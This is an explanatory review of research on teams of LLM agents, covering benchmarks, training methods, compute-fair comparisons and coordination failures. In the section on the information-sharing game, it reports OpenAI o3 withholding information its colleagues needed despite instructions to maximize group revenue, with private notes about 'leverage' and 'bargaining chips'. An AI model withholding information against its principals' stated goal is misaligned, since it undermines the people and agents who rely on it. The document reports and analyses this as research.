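The two GPT-5.5 scores come from the same model on the same tasks, so they are better evidence about rules. Adding a lead and shared task records raised success by about 15 points, and the team with a lead beat a single agent. CooperBench (2026) found that the GPT-5.5 agents had more trouble integrating the features than writing them. Without a lead, partners sometimes copied each other's changes until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost. The lead kept many conflicts from becoming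 failures, but it was also a single point of failure. Broken or partial integrations made up 87% of the team's remaining failures.

Other work on the benchmark has not yet produced comparable results. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that coding agents declare what they intend to change so that software can check whether the changes conflict, but its main test on 30 CooperBench tasks was still at the planning stage. The benchmark's creators released *cooperator-qwen35-35b-a3b-sft*, an open model they fine-tuned for cooperation, but reported no scores for it. The known improvements on CooperBench therefore come from newer models and different rules, and the case for training rests on experiments outside CooperBench.

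### How a team learns from a shared reward

CooperBench gives a reason to expect that training could work. In some successful runs, agents divided the files, agreed on roles or offered a partner a choice between two complete plans, although nobody had told them to. Khatua and colleagues found that these behaviors were rare, but reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on.

To train a team, the developer first runs all the agents together on a task several times, recording every message and action. These runs are called joint rollouts. Suppose the supplier agents attempt the same purchase four times and choose the right supplier only on the third attempt. A program gives the team one shared reward for each attempt, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

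The algorithm then compares each attempt with the average of the group. For G attempts with rewards R(1) to R(G), the advantage of attempt g is

A(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + … + R(G)] / G

The average here is 0.25, which gives the third attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The algorithm uses these numbers to adjust each agent's weights:

change to agent i ∝ sum over g of A(g) × ∇ log P(agent i's messages in attempt g)

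The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the weights to make those messages more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The updated agents then make new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The same advantage applies to every message from every agent, so the credit assignment problem remains. Over enough runs, a useless remark should appear in failures as often as in successes, and its effect should average out. Averaging it out takes more runs as the team grows and its conversations get longer. A developer can also train a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from a point partway through the exchange. If the prediction rises sharply after a message, that message probably deserves the credit.

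A different problem arises when partners learn at the same time, because each agent adapts to a partner that will be different in the next round. Transcripts from earlier rounds then become a poor guide. Suppose the quality agent learns to disclose its costs whenever the purchasing agent lists the suppliers in a table. If the purchasing agent meanwhile learns to stop using tables, the quality agent's habit becomes useless. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents. If every agent has 10 plausible ways to open, two agents have 100 joint openings and four have 10,000, so most combinations never appear in the training data.

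In 2025, Park and colleagues introduced MAPoRL, an early method for training several language models together. The models answered a question separately, then discussed and revised their answers, while a verifier scored both the answers and the discussion. MAGRPO then adapted the group comparison described above from single models to teams whose agents can each have their own weights. *CoRe-Code* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the planner in a code-writing team. Its measure of the gain from collaboration rose during training with all three small Qwen models tested, but that increase doesn't establish that training beats a better workflow.

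### Learning from comparisons between attempts

MAGRPO needs a formula that scores the team's work, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Choosing the better of two attempts is often easier. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained teams from such comparisons.

In each round, the current team attempts a set of tasks, and a comparator, such as an earlier version of the team, attempts the same ones. An annotator picks the winner of each pair. The method assumes that a hidden quality score R lies behind these choices:

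probability that attempt A beats attempt B = 1 / (1 + e^−[R(A) − R(B)])

For example, if A's score is 1 point higher, the annotator should prefer it about 73% of the time. One version of the method, MARLHF, trains a reward model to estimate these scores and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The other, MADPO, adjusts the agents directly, without a reward model, so that messages in winning attempts become more likely relative to those in losing ones.

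The experiments used pairs of small Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In the summary task, one agent wrote a short summary of a post and the other a detailed one. In the coding task, one agent wrote a helper function and the other the main program. In the tool task, the agents divided a set of function calls between them. In the travel task, one agent arranged transport and lodging while the other chose restaurants and sights. The table gives average scores over five runs. Coding and travel scores are pass rates, and tool scores are the share of correct answers. The single model was about as large as the whole team.

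| Setup | Summaries | Coding | Tools | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Single model, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Two agents, untrained, working in parallel | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Two agents, untrained, working in sequence | 21.7 | 62.5 | 25.5 | 66.9 |
| Two agents, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
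| Two agents, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Two agents, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| One coordinator, MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| One coordinator, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |

Training with MAGRPO taught pairs of agents to produce parts that fit together, even though the agents never exchanged a message. Their results rose from 50.0% to 71.3% on coding and from 12.8% to 43.8% on tools.

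Preference learning achieved its best pass rates, 65.8% on coding and 76.4% on travel, with a coordinator, a single larger model that sees everything and writes both agents' parts. These results are hardly evidence that separate agents learned to cooperate. With separate agents, MARLHF raised the coding pass rate to 61.0%, but letting the untrained agents work in sequence did about as well. On tools, the separate agents still scored far below a single untrained model, although each made fewer than half as many calls as that model.

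The tests were also small, with 16 coding problems, 40 tool tasks and 22 trips. Scores for the summaries are much higher after training, but the formula rewards the relative length of the two summaries, their vocabulary and their use of transition words, so a team can score well without writing an accurate summary. Similar formulas were used in place of the annotator on all four tasks, so no person judged any of the attempts. No known test applies these methods to a frontier model.

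The additional experiments show why training a team is difficult. When Liu and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training, MARLHF scored 7.5% on tools. Collecting new ones each round raised this to 14.8%, and giving less weight to older rounds raised it to 22.7%, as one would expect if old transcripts go out of date. With exact rewards, a critic that saw the whole team's history improved coding from MAGRPO's 71.3% to 75.2%, while critics that each saw only one agent's history lowered it to 59.3%. When the reward was an estimate, even the critic that saw the whole team's history lowered coding, from 61.0% to 46.5%, probably because it learned the reward model's mistakes.

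Training could not make up for missing information either. In one setup, the separate agents learned from comparisons with a coordinator that had access to everything, and MARLHF's coding score dropped to 20.3%, far below that of the untrained agents. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents seeing less than the coordinator. An agent cannot learn to reproduce a decision that depends on facts it never receives, so a developer may have to change the communication structure before training can help.

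### Training for unfamiliar partners

Varying the partners in training is one way to keep agents from learning habits that suit only each other. *CollabBench* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using reinforcement learning with simulated players who behave in different ways. In its household task, the model trains on 40 scenarios and is tested on 10 others. However, the researchers created the training players by slightly altering the behavior of 15 profiles from the test set, so the test players may closely resemble the ones the model trained with.

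Rules can also help new agents when one organization controls the workplace. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, Du and colleagues gave new agents the rules that earlier teams had developed. Teams without the rules passed 25.4% of the test cases, teams that could read them passed 34.6%, and teams whose software enforced them passed 41.2%. But an organization cannot enforce its rules this way on an outside broker's agent. To learn whether training helps there, researchers would need to test a trained agent with partners that another developer built on a different model.

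## The case for fewer agents, and for changing rules and models together

Redesigning the rules and training the models both assume a team of agents. The manufacturer could also fix its pump orders by replacing its two agents with one that has both sets of files. That agent would see the freight and the inspection cost together, so nobody would need to disclose anything. The HiddenBench results support this fix, since a single agent with all the facts did far better than groups whose members had to share them with each other.

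Other researchers keep multiple agents and tune the agents' instructions and weights together, because each affects how well the other works.

### What a fair comparison requires

A team makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any teamwork. For example, a developer can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the effect of extra calls with results that Choi and colleagues collected on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time and took less computation than the debate.

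Debate is also more expensive than the number of agents suggests, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate uses as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as k independent answers, where

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

and r is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the messages that each agent reads from its K − 1 partners after the first round. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8, or 23. A fair opponent for this debate is therefore a vote over 23 answers.

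Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies to check for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single run, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling instead. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget. The deficit was only 1.2 points where the studies had explicitly matched some resource. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so we can't infer from these averages how often teams help in general.

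*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites three studies for the claim that simpler systems generally win at matched cost. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) replaced a coding agent that chooses its own steps with a fixed procedure. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that simple retries could match elaborate coding agents. Both results favor simplicity, but neither isolates the effect of communication between agents. The third study, by Venkatesh and Cui (2026), is more relevant because it found that adding agents can hurt performance as coordination overhead accumulates.

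Teams do better in some equal-compute comparisons. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over one model's repeated answers, by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Mixture-of-agents, in which a further model call combines several agents' answers, beat it by 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran the same two methods on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found no statistically significant difference between debate and voting, while mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting. The choice of model and setup can evidently determine whether teams outperform voting.

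In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same number of thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 on questions that require chaining several facts. Their theoretical argument is that a message can lose information about the original input but cannot add any, so one agent that makes perfect use of its input should do at least as well as a team. Real models use long inputs imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this problem is serious enough. Across the 96 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted, single agents led by an average of only 0.7 points, and the lead disappears when comparisons in which the "team" was really one agent refining its own work are excluded.

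### Teams that work with tools

Multiple-choice questions leave little work to divide among agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead used six benchmarks on which agents act through tools. They tested nine models, from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs were simply joined, subagents under an orchestrator, peers who debated, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some peer messages. The table gives average success rates. Choosing the best of the four teams for each benchmark slightly biases the comparison in favor of teams.

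| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | +28.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 |
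| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 |

The finance questions were easy to divide among agents. One could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. PlanCraft tasks, by contrast, consist of short steps that depend on one another. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

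Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and report equal average budgets for reasoning tokens. But the match was loose, because teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent. Extra compute may explain part of the gain on finance, and it makes the losses on PlanCraft look worse.

The paper's best-known result is a rule of thumb that extra agents stop paying once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

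0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second coefficient also loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

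In a follow-up on BrowseComp-Plus with newer models, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34% and 48%. The models that scored lower alone gained more, as the rule predicts, but the regression selected the wrong team design for all three.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service. A language model played the customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They used small and mid-sized models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on policy. Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation.

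The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. In two of the 13, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so the 45% rule predicted that the team would do better, but it did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as much.

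But this team had a serious design fault. The orchestrator gave orders without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and only 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Showing it the definitions raised this to 72% in a trial with 18 orders. Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment with this change, so an advocate of redesign could fairly reply that they had tested a badly designed team.

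### Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly conflicting advice about teams of agents. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its chief product officer, Yan (2025), argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share their full context because every action carries implicit decisions. In Yan's example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine the two. The first two each made reasonable style choices that the other never saw. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, makes clear that the argument was about coding. It fits well with CooperBench's finding that the success rate fell with each added coding agent.

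Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. In passages quoted on the community site of Arize, an AI monitoring company, Anthropic recommends such systems for highly parallel work, for information that exceeds one model's context window (the text it can process at once), and for tasks with many complex tools. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. If the general token figures apply to that test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, so the result doesn't show that the team would win with equal compute.

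The companies disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Anthropic also warned in its post that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. Cognition has since softened its position. Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) revisited the original advice ten months later, and Cognition announced that Devin now used a few specific multi-agent workflows. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) summarizes the new rule as letting extra agents research or review as long as only one agent writes. Anthropic is not known to have revised its account.

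### When one agent is not enough

Merging the supplier agents works only if one agent is allowed to see both sets of files. A hospital and an insurer may be unable to pool their records, and the outside broker's agent belongs to another company. In these cases, separate agents have to exchange information, and the developer needs rules or training to make the exchange reliable.

Splitting information between agents gives them a reason to communicate, but they may still communicate badly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five Llama 3.1 8B agents different parts of the evidence for a choice between four candidates. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Between them, the five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.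 Pooling the information is the safer fix where its owners allow it.

Parallel work is another reason to use a team, though a less strict one. One agent could read 500 company filings in sequence, but it might miss a deadline or exceed its context window. Several agents can divide the filings and report to a lead, as long as their decisions don't depend much on one another. The Flappy Bird example doesn't meet this condition because the background and the bird have to match.

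Independent checking also justifies a second agent, or at least a second model call that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning. Discussion can destroy that independence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, debating agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore collect it before the agents confer. Models that make different mistakes may help, as may an outside check such as a software test.

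### Tuning instructions and weights together

A developer who needs a team may find the rules and the model don't suit each other. In Yang and Shi's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B completed 94.7% of the phone-company tasks alone but only 23.3% as a team. The protocol required plans in a fixed format, and the software could not read 56% of the plans this model wrote. Many runs also hit the token limit, so the format was only part of the problem. The developer could relax the format, train the model to follow it, or do some of both.

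Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, developed a procedure called BetterTogether that alternates between the two. It applies to a pipeline of model calls, each with its own prompt, and needs only a score for the final result. Applied to the supplier agents, it would work as follows:

1. Keep the weights fixed. Try different worked examples in each agent's prompt, and keep the set that produces the most correct orders on practice purchases.
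2. Keep those prompts fixed. Run the practice purchases again, save the successful runs, and fine-tune the model on what each agent wrote in them.
3. Keep the new weights fixed. Search for worked examples again, because the old ones were chosen for a model that has since changed.

The first step helps the second because better prompts produce more successful runs to learn from. Nobody has to grade the intermediate messages. But as with a shared reward, a useless message in a successful run still becomes training data.

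The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, mathematics and classification. Tuning the prompts and weights together beat tuning the weights alone by up to 60% and the prompts alone by up to 6%, on average across models and tasks. A developer who could change only the prompts would therefore have kept most of the benefit.

In *Multi-module GRPO*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average. Their version does this separately for each stage of the pipeline, so search queries are compared with other search queries and final answers with other final answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on classification, search and delegating work without revealing private data. Combined with prompt optimization, the method raised accuracy by 11% on average over the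 untuned model and by 5% over prompt optimization alone. No known rerun of either study uses a model from 2026.

These gains come from pipelines whose order the developer had already fixed. No agent had to decide when to speak, whether to question a partner or when to escalate, so the results provide little evidence about tuning those rules alongside the weights. Joint tuning also has the usual drawbacks of training, and when both parts change at once, it is hard to tell which change helped without testing each separately.

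A joint-tuning study should tune a single agent as thoroughly as the team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tuned the instructions for both, keeping the weights fixed and the total number of model calls equal. Tuning raised the single agent's score by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). With two to three times as much compute, the team only tied the single agent. When Liu and colleagues trained the weights of both the team and the single model, their best pair of models beat a single model about as large as the two combined on coding but lost to it on tool use.

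## Telling a missing ability from a missing rule

Whether a developer should change the rules, the model or both depends partly on what the agents can already do. The supplier agents can ask questions and add freight and inspection costs to a quote, but they ordered from the wrong firm because neither asked. If adding an instruction gets them to ask, training would be an expensive way to fix this task. If they still don't ask, or ask and then ignore the answer, training becomes a better option.

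One test is to change a rule without retraining the model and see whether the score rises. If it rises a lot, the model could already do much of what was missing. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a better rule might have worked. What a higher score shows also depends on how much of the job the rule takes over. For example, when the harness copies both sets of cost records into the opening messages, a correct order shows that the agents can combine facts, but not that they can find out which facts they lack.

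### Where pairs lose points

Sun and colleagues call the coordination gap the "collaboration tax." They measured it by splitting each of 32 puzzles in half between two copies of a model. Eleven puzzles were spatial (such as mazes and maps of one-way streets), eleven were relational (such as family trees and routes through a network), and ten were constraint puzzles (such as seating plans and meeting schedules). A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B, five from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5) and, from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

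A pair might do badly because the model can't merge two partial descriptions, whoever holds them. To check this, the researchers gave a single agent both halves, in the same partial form that a pair receives. This splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (one agent, whole puzzle − one agent, both halves) + (one agent, both halves − pair)

The first part is the cost of merging the halves by reasoning. The second is the cost of merging them through conversation.

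| Puzzle type | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Pair, half each | Share of gap from conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

A single agent kept 93% to 97% of its score when it had to merge the halves itself, so most of the loss came from conversation. This is good evidence that the models can do the reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Conversing usefully is also an ability, and advocates of training would say it is the one they want to train.

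Performance drops most on spatial puzzles, probably because the agents have to agree on a coordinate system and because one wrong step spoils the rest of a path. In a family tree puzzle, by contrast, a wrong answer about one cousin doesn't affect the other answers. The answer to many constraint puzzles is a short list of named items, so two agents have less to misunderstand.

### Four stages of a failed conversation

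Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write free-form descriptions of 700 failures. They grouped the descriptions by similarity into 16 themes and sorted the themes into four stages of a conversation. They then used a model to judge whether each run had completed each stage.

- Grounding means that every claim traces back to something an agent can see or has heard from its partner. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed its walls, and the pair planned a route around walls that weren't there.
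- Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o-mini agents took turns announcing their own clues, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 cells right.
- Integration means writing out the combined information before proposing an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze after agreeing on a single move, without ever putting their maps together.
- Re-derivation means that the agent receiving an answer works it out again before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, proposed a route through that cell and ended the exchange in the same message. Its partner had no chance to object.

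The four stages overlap, since two-thirds of the failed runs missed at least two of them. They also leave some failures unexplained, since 13% of the failed runs missed none. Four human experts relabeled 100 runs to check the model judge's labels. The judge agreed well with the experts' majority label on grounding, querying and integration (kappa of 0.67 to 0.73) but less well on re-derivation (0.51).

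Of the four stages, integration was the best single predictor of the gap, and re-derivation added almost nothing once integration was known. A developer working only from these logs would have focused on getting agents to write out the combined picture, which was probably the wrong stage to work on.

### What the added clauses recovered

The four clauses that the researchers added to the agents' instructions match these stages, and all four are requested rules. The grounding clause requires agents to give a source for every number or position. The querying clause requires an agent to ask one specific question in its second message. The integration clause requires a summary of both views before any final proposal. The re-derivation clause requires the partner to show its own recalculation before the exchange can end, and a bare "I agree" doesn't count.

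Sun and colleagues also dropped each clause in turn to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each version closed, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Clauses in the instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 38.0 | 52.5 ± 32.3 | 38.3 ± 14.1 |
| All but grounding | 37.3 ± 16.2 | −2.4 ± 25.4 | 45.6 ± 35.3 | 27.7 ± 15.1 |
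| All but querying | 12.1 ± 26.0 | 18.4 ± 21.2 | 28.2 ± 20.5 | 18.4 ± 13.4 |
| All but integration | 30.3 ± 9.9 | 27.5 ± 36.8 | 55.2 ± 22.1 | 36.3 ± 13.5 |
| All but re-derivation | 2.3 ± 12.5 | 2.8 ± 37.5 | 29.4 ± 25.6 | 9.9 ± 13.4 |

Dropping the re-derivation clause caused the largest loss, and dropping the integration clause caused almost none. Perhaps an agent that recalculates an answer has to combine the facts anyway, whether or not it writes a summary first. The four losses add up to about 61 points, more than the 38 points that the clauses recovered together, so the clauses must depend on one another. That makes sense, because recalculating is more useful to an agent that has already asked for the missing facts.

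The paper concludes that each type of puzzle has its own bottleneck, namely re-derivation for spatial puzzles, grounding for relational ones and querying for constraint ones. The table supports this only loosely. Dropping re-derivation hurt about as much as dropping grounding on relational puzzles, and about as much as dropping querying on constraint puzzles. A simpler reading is that re-derivation matters for all three types and that how the others rank is uncertain.

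The intervals are too wide to say much more. With all four clauses, the interval for relational puzzles runs from about 3% to 79%. Each type contains only 10 or 11 puzzles, which probably respond very differently from one another. Dividing by the gap also magnifies small changes when the gap is small, so a gain of 0.02 closes 40% of a gap of 0.05 but only 7% of a gap of 0.30. Across all puzzles, only the version without re-derivation has an interval that doesn't overlap with the interval for all four clauses.

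The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main results give an average gain of 0.079, but in an appendix that compares 31 of the puzzles, the score rises from 0.402 to 0.439, less than half that gain, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't name the models used in this part of the study. The clause test probably used weaker models, because the starting score of 0.402 is far below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all 11 models, so the 38% may not apply to a pair of GPT-5 agents.

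The clauses reduced the average conversation from 18.2 turns to 15.9, but the agents wrote 43% more text. Extra writing can help a model reason, so it might account for some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because agents without the re-derivation clause still had three demanding instructions and recovered only a quarter as much.

Since no weights changed, the test shows that the agents already had some of the ability they seemed to lack. It can't explain the remaining half to three-quarters of the gap. The agents may be unable to do what the clauses require, or they may ignore them. A harness that kept the exchange open until it received a recalculation would help distinguish the two, but the study didn't include one.

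### The argument from better models

People who expect better models to solve coordination problems can also cite this study. The weakest models lost about half their solo score in pairs, but GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869, a loss of 8%. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents even beat a single agent. All the models worked under the same basic rules, so the difference came from the models.

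Results from mixed pairs support the same conclusion. Two GPT-4.1-nano agents averaged 0.352, but replacing one with GPT-5 raised the score to 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which agent spoke first. That gain of 35 to 40 points is several times the gain from the four clauses, although the clauses cost far less than a better model.

But these puzzles are small enough that a strong model can describe its whole half in one message, which isn't possible with a large codebase. On CooperBench, pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents under the original rules still solved only half as many tasks as one agent. A gap that shrinks on puzzles may therefore persist in longer work. Better models might also follow a good protocol more reliably, which would make rules more useful.

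A more capable model doesn't always cooperate more, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 in a game where agents lose nothing by helping, and found no clear relationship between general ability and group performance. The correlation was 0.16, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. More usefully, the study also tries to separate agents that can't cooperate from agents that can but don't.

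### Unable or unwilling

In the game, ten copies of a model play employees of a company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. The game lasts 20 rounds, and on its turn an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit.

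An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. It earns nothing for sending information, but sending costs nothing either, and the sender keeps its copy. If R(i) is agent i's own revenue, then the group's revenue is

W = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(10)

When agent i sends a piece that a colleague needs, R(i) stays the same and W can rise. Every agent has instructions to maximize W, so an agent that follows them should always send. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to send or to refuse. A simple program that requests everything it lacks, sends everything anyone requests and submits at once completes about 204 tasks.

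Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the software requests every missing piece, and the agents only have to send and submit. With automatic sending, the software supplies any piece an agent requests, so no agent can withhold one. They also tried two milder changes in separate runs of the original game. One was a written three-step protocol telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit as soon as they can. The other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204, averaged over five runs in each setting.

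| Model | Original game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Written protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
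| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

The clearest case of unwillingness is o3. It completed 17% of the possible tasks in the original game but 95% when the software did the sending, so it evidently knew how to request and submit. The agents also wrote private notes each round, and 39% of o3's contained language about withholding information or gaining leverage. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip," although the game involved no bargaining. Such notes may not reveal why a model acted as it did, but o3's match its behavior.

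Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It did well when the software made the requests but badly when it had to make them itself, even when answers were guaranteed. It seems to have been cooperative but poor at working out what to ask for and when to submit.

The classification of o3-mini is less convincing. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate because it completed only 17% with automatic requests. But in the original game it answered 95% of requests truthfully, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output fell by two-thirds when the requests became automatic. It more likely couldn't keep up with the number of requests, which would be a lack of ability. The experiment identifies which half of the exchange breaks down, but explaining why requires other evidence.

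According to the paper's abstract, protocols should help models that lack competence, and small incentives should help models that won't share. But the protocol helped more than the bonus for seven of the eight models, including GPT-5-mini, which the paper also classes as uncooperative. Only o3 did better with the bonus. Relative gains can also mislead. GPT-4.1-mini's output rose 64% with the protocol, but only from about 12 completed tasks to 19.

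The bonus is also an interaction rule, because it attaches a consequence to an action, and automatic sending is an enforced rule. Asking o3 to cooperate raised the score from 17% to 31%, offering the bonus raised it to 49%, and sending automatically raised it to 95%. A developer who can enforce sharing this way doesn't need to train o3 to be more helpful. But enforcement was easy because the directory listed every piece by name. Sharing news like the supplier's possible bankruptcy would still depend on an agent being willing to mention it.

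A third change hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-5-mini rose from 39% to 57%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 55%. Claude's results varied so much between runs that its drop could be chance. Because all three kinds of information were hidden at once, the cause of either shift is unclear.

### Rules that bring out hidden facts

In HiddenBench, a fairly light rule revealed a great deal of ability. The agents don't know that the others hold different facts, and the protocol Li and colleagues gave them didn't tell them. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then summarize the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before they vote.

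On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite groups from 4.3% to 74.3%. Copying every fact into the opening messages had worked even better, but it left the agents nothing to find out. Here they still had to choose which facts to share. The results are strong evidence that these models could pool information but lacked a procedure that led them to do it.

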